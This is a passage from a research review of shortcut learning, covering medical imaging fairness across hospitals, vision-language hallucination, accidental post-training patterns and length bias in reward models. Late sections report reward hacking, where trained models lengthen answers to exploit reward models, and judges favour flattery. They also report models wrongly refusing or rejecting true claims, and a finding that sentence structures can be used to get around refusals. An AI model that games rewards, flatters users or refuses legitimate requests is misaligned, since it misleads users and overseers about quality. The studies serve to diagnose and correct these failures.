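|---|---|---|
| 10 where a shortcut misleads | 8 | 4 |
| 60 easy ones | 60 | 60 |
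| 30 ordinary ones | 12 | 24 |
| All 100 | 80 | 88 |

The stronger model is better overall, but on the first two rows together, which make up 70% of the test set, its accuracy is 91%, compared with 97% for the weaker model. Only ten examples cause this reversal. Likewise, the 77% figure for chest X-rays does not mean that better models are less reliable for 77% of patients.

It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded examples resemble the training data, with the animal in the centre and in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the subset had a finding in the category "Pleural Other", slightly more than the 61% overall. Descriptions written by a language model were inconsistent, and for the photographs in VLCS they included "x-ray or radiographic". OODSelect finds examples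 on which better models do worse, but it does not identify the shortcut responsible, if there is one.

### Tests that change the correlation

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by building the change into the dataset. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can recognise dog breeds on backgrounds that went with other breeds in training. In the one-to-one version, each breed goes with its own background. In the many-to-many version, a group of breeds goes with a group of backgrounds, so no single pairing reveals the shortcut. Each version has three levels of difficulty. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, none of the group-robustness methods tested exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest level, and the errors showed that the models relied on the backgrounds.

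Lynch and colleagues found no correlation, positive or negative, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Teney and colleagues object that the study could not have found one, because its models were tuned for accuracy on familiar data and all scored 98% to 99% on it. The results on the hard settings still show that these models fail, but they do not show whether a model with slightly lower accuracy on familiar data would have done much better.

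Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) found a result like DomainBed's in medical data. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, they report that domain generalisation methods did not consistently outperform ERM on real medical images. The methods brought limited gains in some of the tests where the researchers had created the shift themselves. One possible reason is that shortcuts often remain useful despite ordinary differences between hospitals, so relying on them does not put ERM at a disadvantage.

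Even in a valid test, the training domains must contain enough information to expose the shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added domains to Colored MNIST. When an extra domain linked colour to the label in the usual direction, accuracy in the worst domain was still far from the median. The two were much closer when the link in the extra domain was mostly reversed.

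### Methods that beat ERM on valid tests

By 2026, several methods beat ERM on tests with a harmful correlation, but the margin depends on the amount of data and on the information the method is given. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a version of Colored MNIST with training sets of two sizes. The oracle is a model given the digits in grey, so it cannot use colour. The table gives accuracy in the shifted domain, with standard deviations over five runs.

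| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% ± 2.5 | 90.0% ± 1.2 |
| IRM | 72.0% ± 2.2 | 91.0% ± 0.9 |
| Adversarial removal of colour | 74.5% ± 1.8 | 91.5% ± 1.0 |
| Oracle | 82.0% ± 1.2 | 93.0% ± 0.8 |

Removing colour adversarially raised accuracy by 5.5 points with the smaller training set but only 1.5 points with the larger one. IRM's gains were even smaller, about the size of the variation between runs. The paper suggests that special methods do best when the shortcut is simple and changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Most of the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so these methods should help less there.

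Group DRO and balancing the groups give the most consistent gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, but both need group labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses unlabelled images from the new domain instead. It reports accuracy gains over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Some older adaptation methods did worse than ERM in the same comparison, even though they also had access to the new domain. The paper attributes this to matching the overall distribution of features, which can align backgrounds or colours across domains instead of the objects. These gains do not address the challenge from DomainBed, where methods see no data from the test domain during training.

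Domain generalisation methods may also have an advantage over ERM when labels are noisy. According to *Understanding Domain Generalization*, label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious correlations when data is limited, while some domain generalisation methods resist this effect. The benefit appeared in synthetic experiments.

Another approach is to change the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the features the user alters happen to be those that vary between domains. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) deliberately targets the background. It cuts out the object in each training image and uses an image generator to paint four new backgrounds behind it, so that background and label are no longer correlated. This does not need photographs of waterbirds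 on land, but the user has to know that the background is the shortcut.

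## Observational studies of medical models across hospitals

Hospital data contain shortcuts that nobody planned, unlike Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which were built to contain specific ones. The data also record patients' age and sex, and sometimes race, so researchers can measure shortcuts, fairness and performance in new domains on the same images. Most of this work uses chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections of them.

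### Hospital markings in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The usual training data combined positive images from a set of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites with negative images from a set of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single US hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sets therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, as if the Waterbirds dataset had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

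The networks did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did not narrow the difference. To check whether the loss came from different definitions of the disease in the two test sets, the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the loss remained.

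Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the image edges and the laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one (a decrease of 5.63). Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show that a marker can change the network's prediction but not how often this happens.

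Networks trained on a second dataset also performed well on images from that dataset and poorly on images from other sources. This dataset had seemed less likely to contain spurious correlations because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. However, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

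Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at those that supplied the training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on sex will still perform well at the new hospital. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance.

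*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, using classifiers that respond to one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. One of the three, BIMCV, is related to the collection that supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second training set. The BIMCV result is compatible with theirs, because images can match in sharpness and contrast but differ in their markers, and because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from another collection.

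Similar problems occur with other conditions. *ShortKit-ML* cites earlier work in which knowing which scanner model was used strongly predicted hip fractures. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models' specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell by up to 24% in new clinical settings. Sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) stayed above 85% in most of these tests. Differences in patients or equipment can also cause such losses, so they do not measure reliance on shortcuts.

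### Race in images that show no visible sign of it

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a cue that is much harder to remove than a marker, which a hospital can crop out once someone has noticed it. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible. They also tested whether simpler information could explain the networks' success.

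| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The networks could also predict race in images from other hospitals. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, so no single part of the image was responsible. They could still predict race after a filter had removed so much detail that people could not make out any anatomy, and they did better than chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels. A doctor who checked a model's diagnosis against the X-ray would therefore be unable to see that the model had relied on race.

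Gichoya and colleagues could not find what the networks were using to predict race from X-rays. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions, and they attributed these predictions to known confounders, such as conditions that are more common in one group. Both studies may be right, because X-rays and heart ultrasound show different things. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

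Researchers trained all these networks to predict race, so their success does not show whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses race.

### Fairness at home and in new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest study of this question in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. There was one network for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods included ERM, Group DRO and both forms of adversarial training. For the new domain, they merged five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. These differ greatly from the Boston data in prevalence. For example, effusion (fluid around the lungs) appears in 20.0% of the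 images from Boston, 38.6% of those from California and 5.9% of those from Spain.

The researchers measured unfairness by comparing how often the model missed illness in different groups of patients, because this error is the most likely to delay treatment. For a given disease, they used the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed. For the task "No Finding", where a positive answer means a clear X-ray, they used the share of patients with some finding whom the model called healthy. Under ERM, this share differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups.

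They then used probes to recover the attribute from each network's features. Networks whose features revealed more about it also tended to be less fair:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | sex | 0.59 |

Methods that target shortcuts worked well in Boston. In diagnosing an enlarged heart, ERM had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, which Group DRO and adversarial training could close while keeping a similar AUROC. On "No Finding", however, fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age), as expected from the theory of equalized odds.

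The preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), shows that the gaps between groups before correction vary widely with the kind of image. In eye scans, the gap was 43 points between age groups and 3 points between the sexes. In skin images, the gaps were below 2 points, which left little to correct.

Models with higher AUROC at the hospital where they were trained also tended to have higher AUROC in new hospitals, a pattern similar to accuracy on the line. Fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between a model's fairness gap at the training hospital and its gap in new hospitals was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute and positive but below 0.5 in three more. In the other eight, models that were fairer at the training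 hospital were usually fairer in new hospitals too, but a hospital that receives a model cannot tell in advance whether this will hold.

A simple decomposition shows how a fair model can become unfair. For women and men,

gap in the new hospital = gap at home + rise in women's error rate − rise in men's error rate.

Yang and colleagues applied this to an ERM model for "No Finding" that they had trained on the Californian data and moved to Boston, the reverse of their main experiment. At home, the gap between the sexes was 0.1 points, too small to be significant. In Boston, the share of ill patients whom the model called healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men:

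0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points.

The sum works only if women had the slightly higher rate at home, where the paper reports a gap of −0.1. The model got worse for both sexes, but mostly for women. The formula is an identity that holds for any model, so it shows where the change occurred but not why. It also shows why training for fairness at home can fail, since that training mainly affects the first term.

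Someone who has no data from a new hospital must choose a model by its results on the data they already have. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the six training methods, marginal adversarial training did best.

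The advantage may well be real, but the reported p-values, which are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the evidence for it. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce a value that small. The researchers presumably compared their 1,000 bootstrap resamples instead, in which case drawing more resamples would have lowered the p-value further. The 42 combinations also share patients and tasks, so they are not independent.

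### Shortcut testing

The correlations from Boston leave open whether encoding an attribute makes a model unfair or merely goes along with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tried to settle this by changing the encoding deliberately. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a second output to the diagnostic network that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
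2. Train many versions of the network. In some, the age output pushes the features to carry more information about age, and in others the push is reversed so that they carry less.
3. Use a linear probe to measure how accurately each version's features predict age.
4. Check whether unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information.

They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance. Because age often has a real link to disease, this definition suits it better than one that treats every use of the attribute as spurious.

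Their measure of unfairness follows equalized odds but treats age as continuous. They fit one logistic regression of the model's answers on age among patients with the disease and another among patients without it, then average the absolute values of the two slopes. A value of s means the odds of a positive answer change by a factor of e^(10s) over ten years, so 0.02 corresponds to about 22% per decade.

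For effusion, they trained 125 networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Patients with an effusion were only about three years older on average than those without. They also deleted images to make two other versions of the data, one with an age difference of 11 years and one with almost none. Another test used skin photographs, in which patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. In the table, a negative correlation means that networks with more information about age were less fair.

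| Data | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger age difference | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced ages | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The first three rows are what we would expect if the test detects shortcuts. The acne model was very unfair to older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between this unfairness and the model's encoding of age. They suggest other causes, such as a condition that looks different at different ages, or poorer labels for some patients. Their finding is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation for acne is almost as strong as the one that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and the two results fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold.

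The test did detect a shortcut based on race in the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, where the correlation between encoding of race and unfairness was 0.47. Some of the altered networks for this diagnosis were fairer than the original and just as accurate. With the original effusion data, reducing the information about age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate.

Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average unfairness of 0.0016, while those trained on the data with the larger age difference had 0.0384, 24 times as much. The amount of information a model encodes about an attribute is therefore a poor guide to its fairness unless one also knows how the attribute and the disease were related in its training data.

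### The dispute over encoded demographics

Parikh and colleagues go further and argue that the ability to recover a patient's group from a model's features does not, by itself, explain unfairness. A small calculation supports them. With the prevalences from the medical test example, 20% in group A and 60% in group B, a model whose only feature is a perfect diagnosis makes no errors. Yet anyone who guesses a patient's group from that feature reaches an AUROC of

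0.5 + (0.60 − 0.20)/2 = 0.70.

The model encodes group membership because the disease does.

The same calculation shows the limits of this defence. In Parikh and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary X-ray models encoded sex well enough to predict it with an AUROC of 0.98. A yes-or-no diagnosis could predict sex that well only if prevalence differed by 96 percentage points between men and women, so most of the information about sex in those models had nothing to do with the label. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that all their ordinary models encoded demographics more strongly than accurate prediction required, and that this creates a real risk of shortcuts. On their two X-ray tasks, the models that encoded less about sex also had smaller gaps in error rates, which agrees with the pattern in Boston.

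Researchers disagree about how much demographic information to remove. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing it may be the key to models that stay fair at other hospitals. Parikh and colleagues would keep only the smallest amount needed for accurate and fair predictions, because removing all of it harms prediction when prevalence differs.

Neither study alone can settle the causal question. The Boston networks differed in training method and settings, and any of these differences could change both the encoding and the gap. For example, a strong adversarial penalty may shrink the gap by levelling down. Yang and colleagues excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.7, which removes only the worst such cases. Parikh and colleagues prove that encoding need not be harmful, but they do not show that it is harmless in real models. Their X-rays came from a single dataset, so they did not test whether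 less encoding helps in a new hospital.

Brown and colleagues' design comes closest to an experiment because they deliberately changed the encoding, but training against age can also disturb other features correlated with age, including signs of disease. Their results are consistent with encoding being necessary but not sufficient for a demographic shortcut. If so, the amount of encoding can help to choose among models trained on the same data, as in Boston, but a high value does not prove that a model is unfair.

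It is unclear why adversarial training gave Yang and colleagues the models that were fairest abroad, since it barely removed any information about sex in Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments. If it removed as little in Boston, its benefit must have come from something other than removing that information.

### Finding out what changed between hospitals

The decomposition by sex measures how much each group lost in the move but doesn't explain why. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to look for the reason, given a small set of labelled data from the new hospital. The method starts from a causal graph of the task, such as one in which age affects both the disease and the image, and the disease affects the image. It then adds the hospital as a variable and tests which parts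 of the graph the hospital changes directly.

For each variable, the test reweights the data so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in both hospitals, then compares the variable's average in each. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones everywhere. Half the patients are older in the first hospital and 80% in the second, so prevalence is 20% in the first and 26% in the second. After reweighting so that half the patients in each hospital are older, prevalence is 20% in both. The hospitals differ in their patients' ages, but the hospital has no separate effect on the disease. If a difference remained after reweighting, the hospital would also affect the disease or its labelling directly.

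The answer matters because each kind of fairness survives only certain changes. If V stands for the inputs that the model uses:

- The demographic-parity gap stays the same if the distribution of V within each group of people does.
- The equalized-odds gap stays the same if the distribution of V does among people with the same attribute and the same label.

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to a model that recognised skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from two US states. Its accuracy there differed by only about 1 point between age groups, but on 1,843 cases from Colombia the difference was almost 13 points. The tests found changes at every level, so none of the requirements for fairness to carry over were met. The Colombian patients were older, the prevalence of three conditions differed even after adjustment for age and sex, and images of patients with the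 same condition differed between the two countries. For example, older women with one common type of skin growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US.

In their second case, the researchers took a model trained on 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units to predict stays longer than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's heart units. The gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and better for them than for others in the heart units.

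Correcting the model for equalized odds by age reduced the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, the model's original setting. In the heart units, the same correction raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

The tests can show that something changed, but a negative result does not rule out a change, especially with few patients. They also depend on the assumed graph and cannot account for unrecorded variables. In intensive care, the main cause was probably the reason for admission, which the data did not include.

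### Unfairness that comes from the label

A model can also be unfair without relying on a shortcut, if its label measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that US health organisations used to select patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Among patients the system rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

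The system predicted the cost of care, which its makers used as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but next year's care will cost $10,000 for the White patient and $8,000 for the Black patient. A system that predicts both costs correctly and offers help above $9,000 will select only the White patient.

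Methods against shortcuts would not help here because, like equalized odds, they assume the label is correct. Past spending may also predict future spending in every hospital, and invariant training would then keep it as a core feature. Testing in a new hospital would not help if access to care is unequal there too.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

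## Tests of pretrained language and vision-language models

Pretraining, the first stage of training on very broad data, reduces a model's reliance on shortcuts in some cases, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still found this reliance in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Pretraining may help because a model trained on images and text from across the web has probably seen exceptions to most correlations. For example, Waterbirds contains 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and such a model has probably seen many more.

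### Missed objects and hallucinated ones

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Their method looks for objects that change a model's answer about a different object, the target. For a target such as a fire hydrant, it has four steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model, proposes 32 things that often appear near the target, such as a road. Filters then remove parts of the target and things that are hard to detect.
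2. An object detector scores every image for each remaining cue.
3. For each cue, the model under test looks at the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest. It answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is present.
4. The cue with the largest difference in answers becomes the target's main spurious cue.

Hosseini and colleagues ran this test on images that contain the target object to measure recognition. They also ran it on images without the target to measure hallucination, meaning reporting an object that is absent. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, first with the cue present and then with it absent. COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes.

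| Model | Target present, COCO | Target absent, COCO | Target absent, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 / 80.1 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 12.1 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 9.0 / 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 / 67.6 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 5.2 / 0.2 |

Recognition on COCO fell by 10 to 20 points when the cue was missing, and the models reported absent objects 5 to 26 times as often when it was present. A street without a hydrant is like the empty lakes that Ming and colleagues' classifier labelled as waterbirds, because the cue is there but the object is not. That classifier had to choose between two kinds of bird, whereas these models could answer "no" and usually did.

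The figures are for the worst cue for each target, and picking the largest of many measured differences exaggerates its size. Suppose a model recognises a target in 90% of images, whatever else they show. The difference in recognition rate between two sets of 50 images would then have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the largest of 20 independent differences would average about 11 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that they were statistically significant, but the true gaps are probably smaller than those in the table.

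Part of the problem lies in how the models process images. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from Qwen2-VL's image component, without the language component. On a set of ImageNet classes known for strong spurious cues, these classifiers lost about 6 points of accuracy when the cue was missing, about as much as the full model did.

Warning the models about the cue helped little. When the question named the strongest cue, Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate with the cue present fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition rate without the cue also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. The warning seems to have made Qwen2-VL answer "yes" less often in general. Llama-3.2's results barely changed.

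Spurious correlations also cause problems for text-only models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests hallucination detectors on synthetic data with planted correlations, and notes that spurious correlations often lead to confident errors. A detector that flags only low-confidence answers will miss these errors, and detectors built from classifiers often miss confident errors too.

### Training on examples of misleading cues

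In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They kept 194 for which both GPT-4o and human annotators attributed the error to a spurious feature. An open umbrella, for example, might lead a model to answer that it is raining despite visible sunshine. For each question, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without. They retained the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it.

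Fifteen models scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original images, where random guessing would score 40.7%. They scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly due to selection, since GPT-4o had already answered every question incorrectly, but scores below chance suggest that the other models tended to choose the same wrong answers.

Asking models to identify possible spurious features and ignore them helped more here than the warnings did in Hosseini and colleagues' tests. This prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about the level of guessing. Further training had a larger effect. When Yang, Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the generated images for some of the correlations, its accuracy on the other correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%.

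They interpret this as a general ability to avoid shortcuts, but the model also lost 14 points on ordinary questions. In the training images, the misleading feature always pointed to a wrong answer, so part of what the model learned may be to avoid the obvious answer, much as Learning from Failure did with colour on Colored MNIST. The test set also has only about 25 original questions.

### Patterns that developers did not mean to teach

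After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of how an assistant should behave. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn accidental patterns from these examples. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The error depended on the exact wording, as the model rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts but "2+5=7?" in none of 20.

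Murray and colleagues found such failures with an automated search. One language model writes prompts with random combinations of features, another scores the replies, and later rounds favour the features that produced the worst replies. The search found inappropriate refusals, rebuttals or computer code in every model they tested. Because it looks for failures, it does not show how common they are in ordinary use.

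To find the causes, they studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published the data from this later stage of training. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Rejecting every such question fits the 250 examples and requires no knowledge of history, much like the shorter rules described earlier. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims, it rejected fewer true claims but still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

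Such patterns can distort benchmark scores. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for short answers. The change made Tülu 3's answers 70% shorter on average and lowered its accuracy by 14%, but barely affected a model trained on other data.

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can usually observe a failure but not trace its cause. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and that people can exploit this to get around refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because it was not possible to confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the correlation.

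Most of the methods in earlier sections also need attribute labels, so published data would not be enough for them. CivilComments records which identities a comment mentions, but Yang, Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to label all possible spurious features in web-scale data. Researchers therefore cannot calculate accuracy for every group. They have to infer spurious cues from errors or use another model to suggest them, and that model may miss the same ones.

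It is also unclear what counts as an unfamiliar input for a model trained on much of the web. A photo of a street without a hydrant is ordinary, so a detector that flags only unusual images would accept it, even though the model may wrongly predict a hydrant.

### Demographic gaps in medical models

Medical vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with doctors' reports, without a separate label for each disease, which might avoid some of the bias in such labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*. They used CheXzero, a model that can look for any condition named in a text prompt, and five collections of chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam.

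On 666 X-rays from California, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, with AUROCs between 0.917 and 0.938 for three conditions. But the share of ill patients it missed varied more between groups than the share the radiologists missed. The comparison by race probably includes few Black patients. If these images had the same mix as the full Californian collection, only about 36 would show Black patients, and not all of those patients would have the condition being diagnosed. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, cannot come from 666 images and probably have the same flaw as those in the later Boston study.

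The larger collections give firmer evidence. On the Boston X-rays, the model wrongly classified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients. Among women, this error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. In the Spanish data, the researchers examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. For 31 of them, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 points between the sexes, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients.

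A simple classifier predicted sex from CheXzero's features with an AUROC of 0.92 and identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The three radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the demographic information encoded in the features could explain the missed diagnoses, but they did not vary that information, so the dispute over encoded demographics applies here too.

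### Reward models that prefer longer answers

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), such that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁))).

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

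A reward model can learn a shortcut even if people care only about quality. Suppose quality q has a variance of 1, and the reward model's inputs are length and a rough measure of content, each equal to q plus separate noise with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of quality gives each input a weight of 1/3, because longer answers tend to be better. Adding words therefore raises the score even if the content doesn't improve. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation, in which a reward model gave length a weight of about 0.53 although length had no effect on preferences.

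Training against the reward model magnifies such errors. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(R(x, y)/β).

With β = 0.1, a useless extra unit of length multiplies an answer's probability relative to the shorter version by exp(0.333/0.1), or about 28. Training therefore pushes the language model towards the answers that the reward model overrates, whereas a bird classifier has no influence over which photographs it receives.

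Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such preferences with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models preferred the flattering answer about as often as people did, which was about half the time, while commercial language models used as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

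Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how a language model exploits a preference for length. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, and 27% and 53% remained on the other two datasets.

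They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. The judge may favour longer answers, but length alone does not explain its choices. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer still.

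### Remedies borrowed from work on spurious correlations

Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On another dataset, the correlation hardly changed.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues to reward models, so that changing an irrelevant feature should not change the score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) borrows adversarial training from domain adaptation. Its method, CausalRM, does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. It divides a reward model's features into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second network is trained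 to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the main network is trained to prevent this.

The reward model CausalRM was tested on data with a planted shortcut. The opening "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of each in the test data. The shortcut lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, but CausalRM's by only 1.7.

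It is less clear why the method works. The opening predicts preferences in the altered training data, so the second network encourages the main network to keep it out of the unused part, but not out of the part that determines the reward. A separate penalty limits how much information the reward part can hold. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a penalty but no second network, lost 4.0 points, so the penalty may account for much of the benefit.

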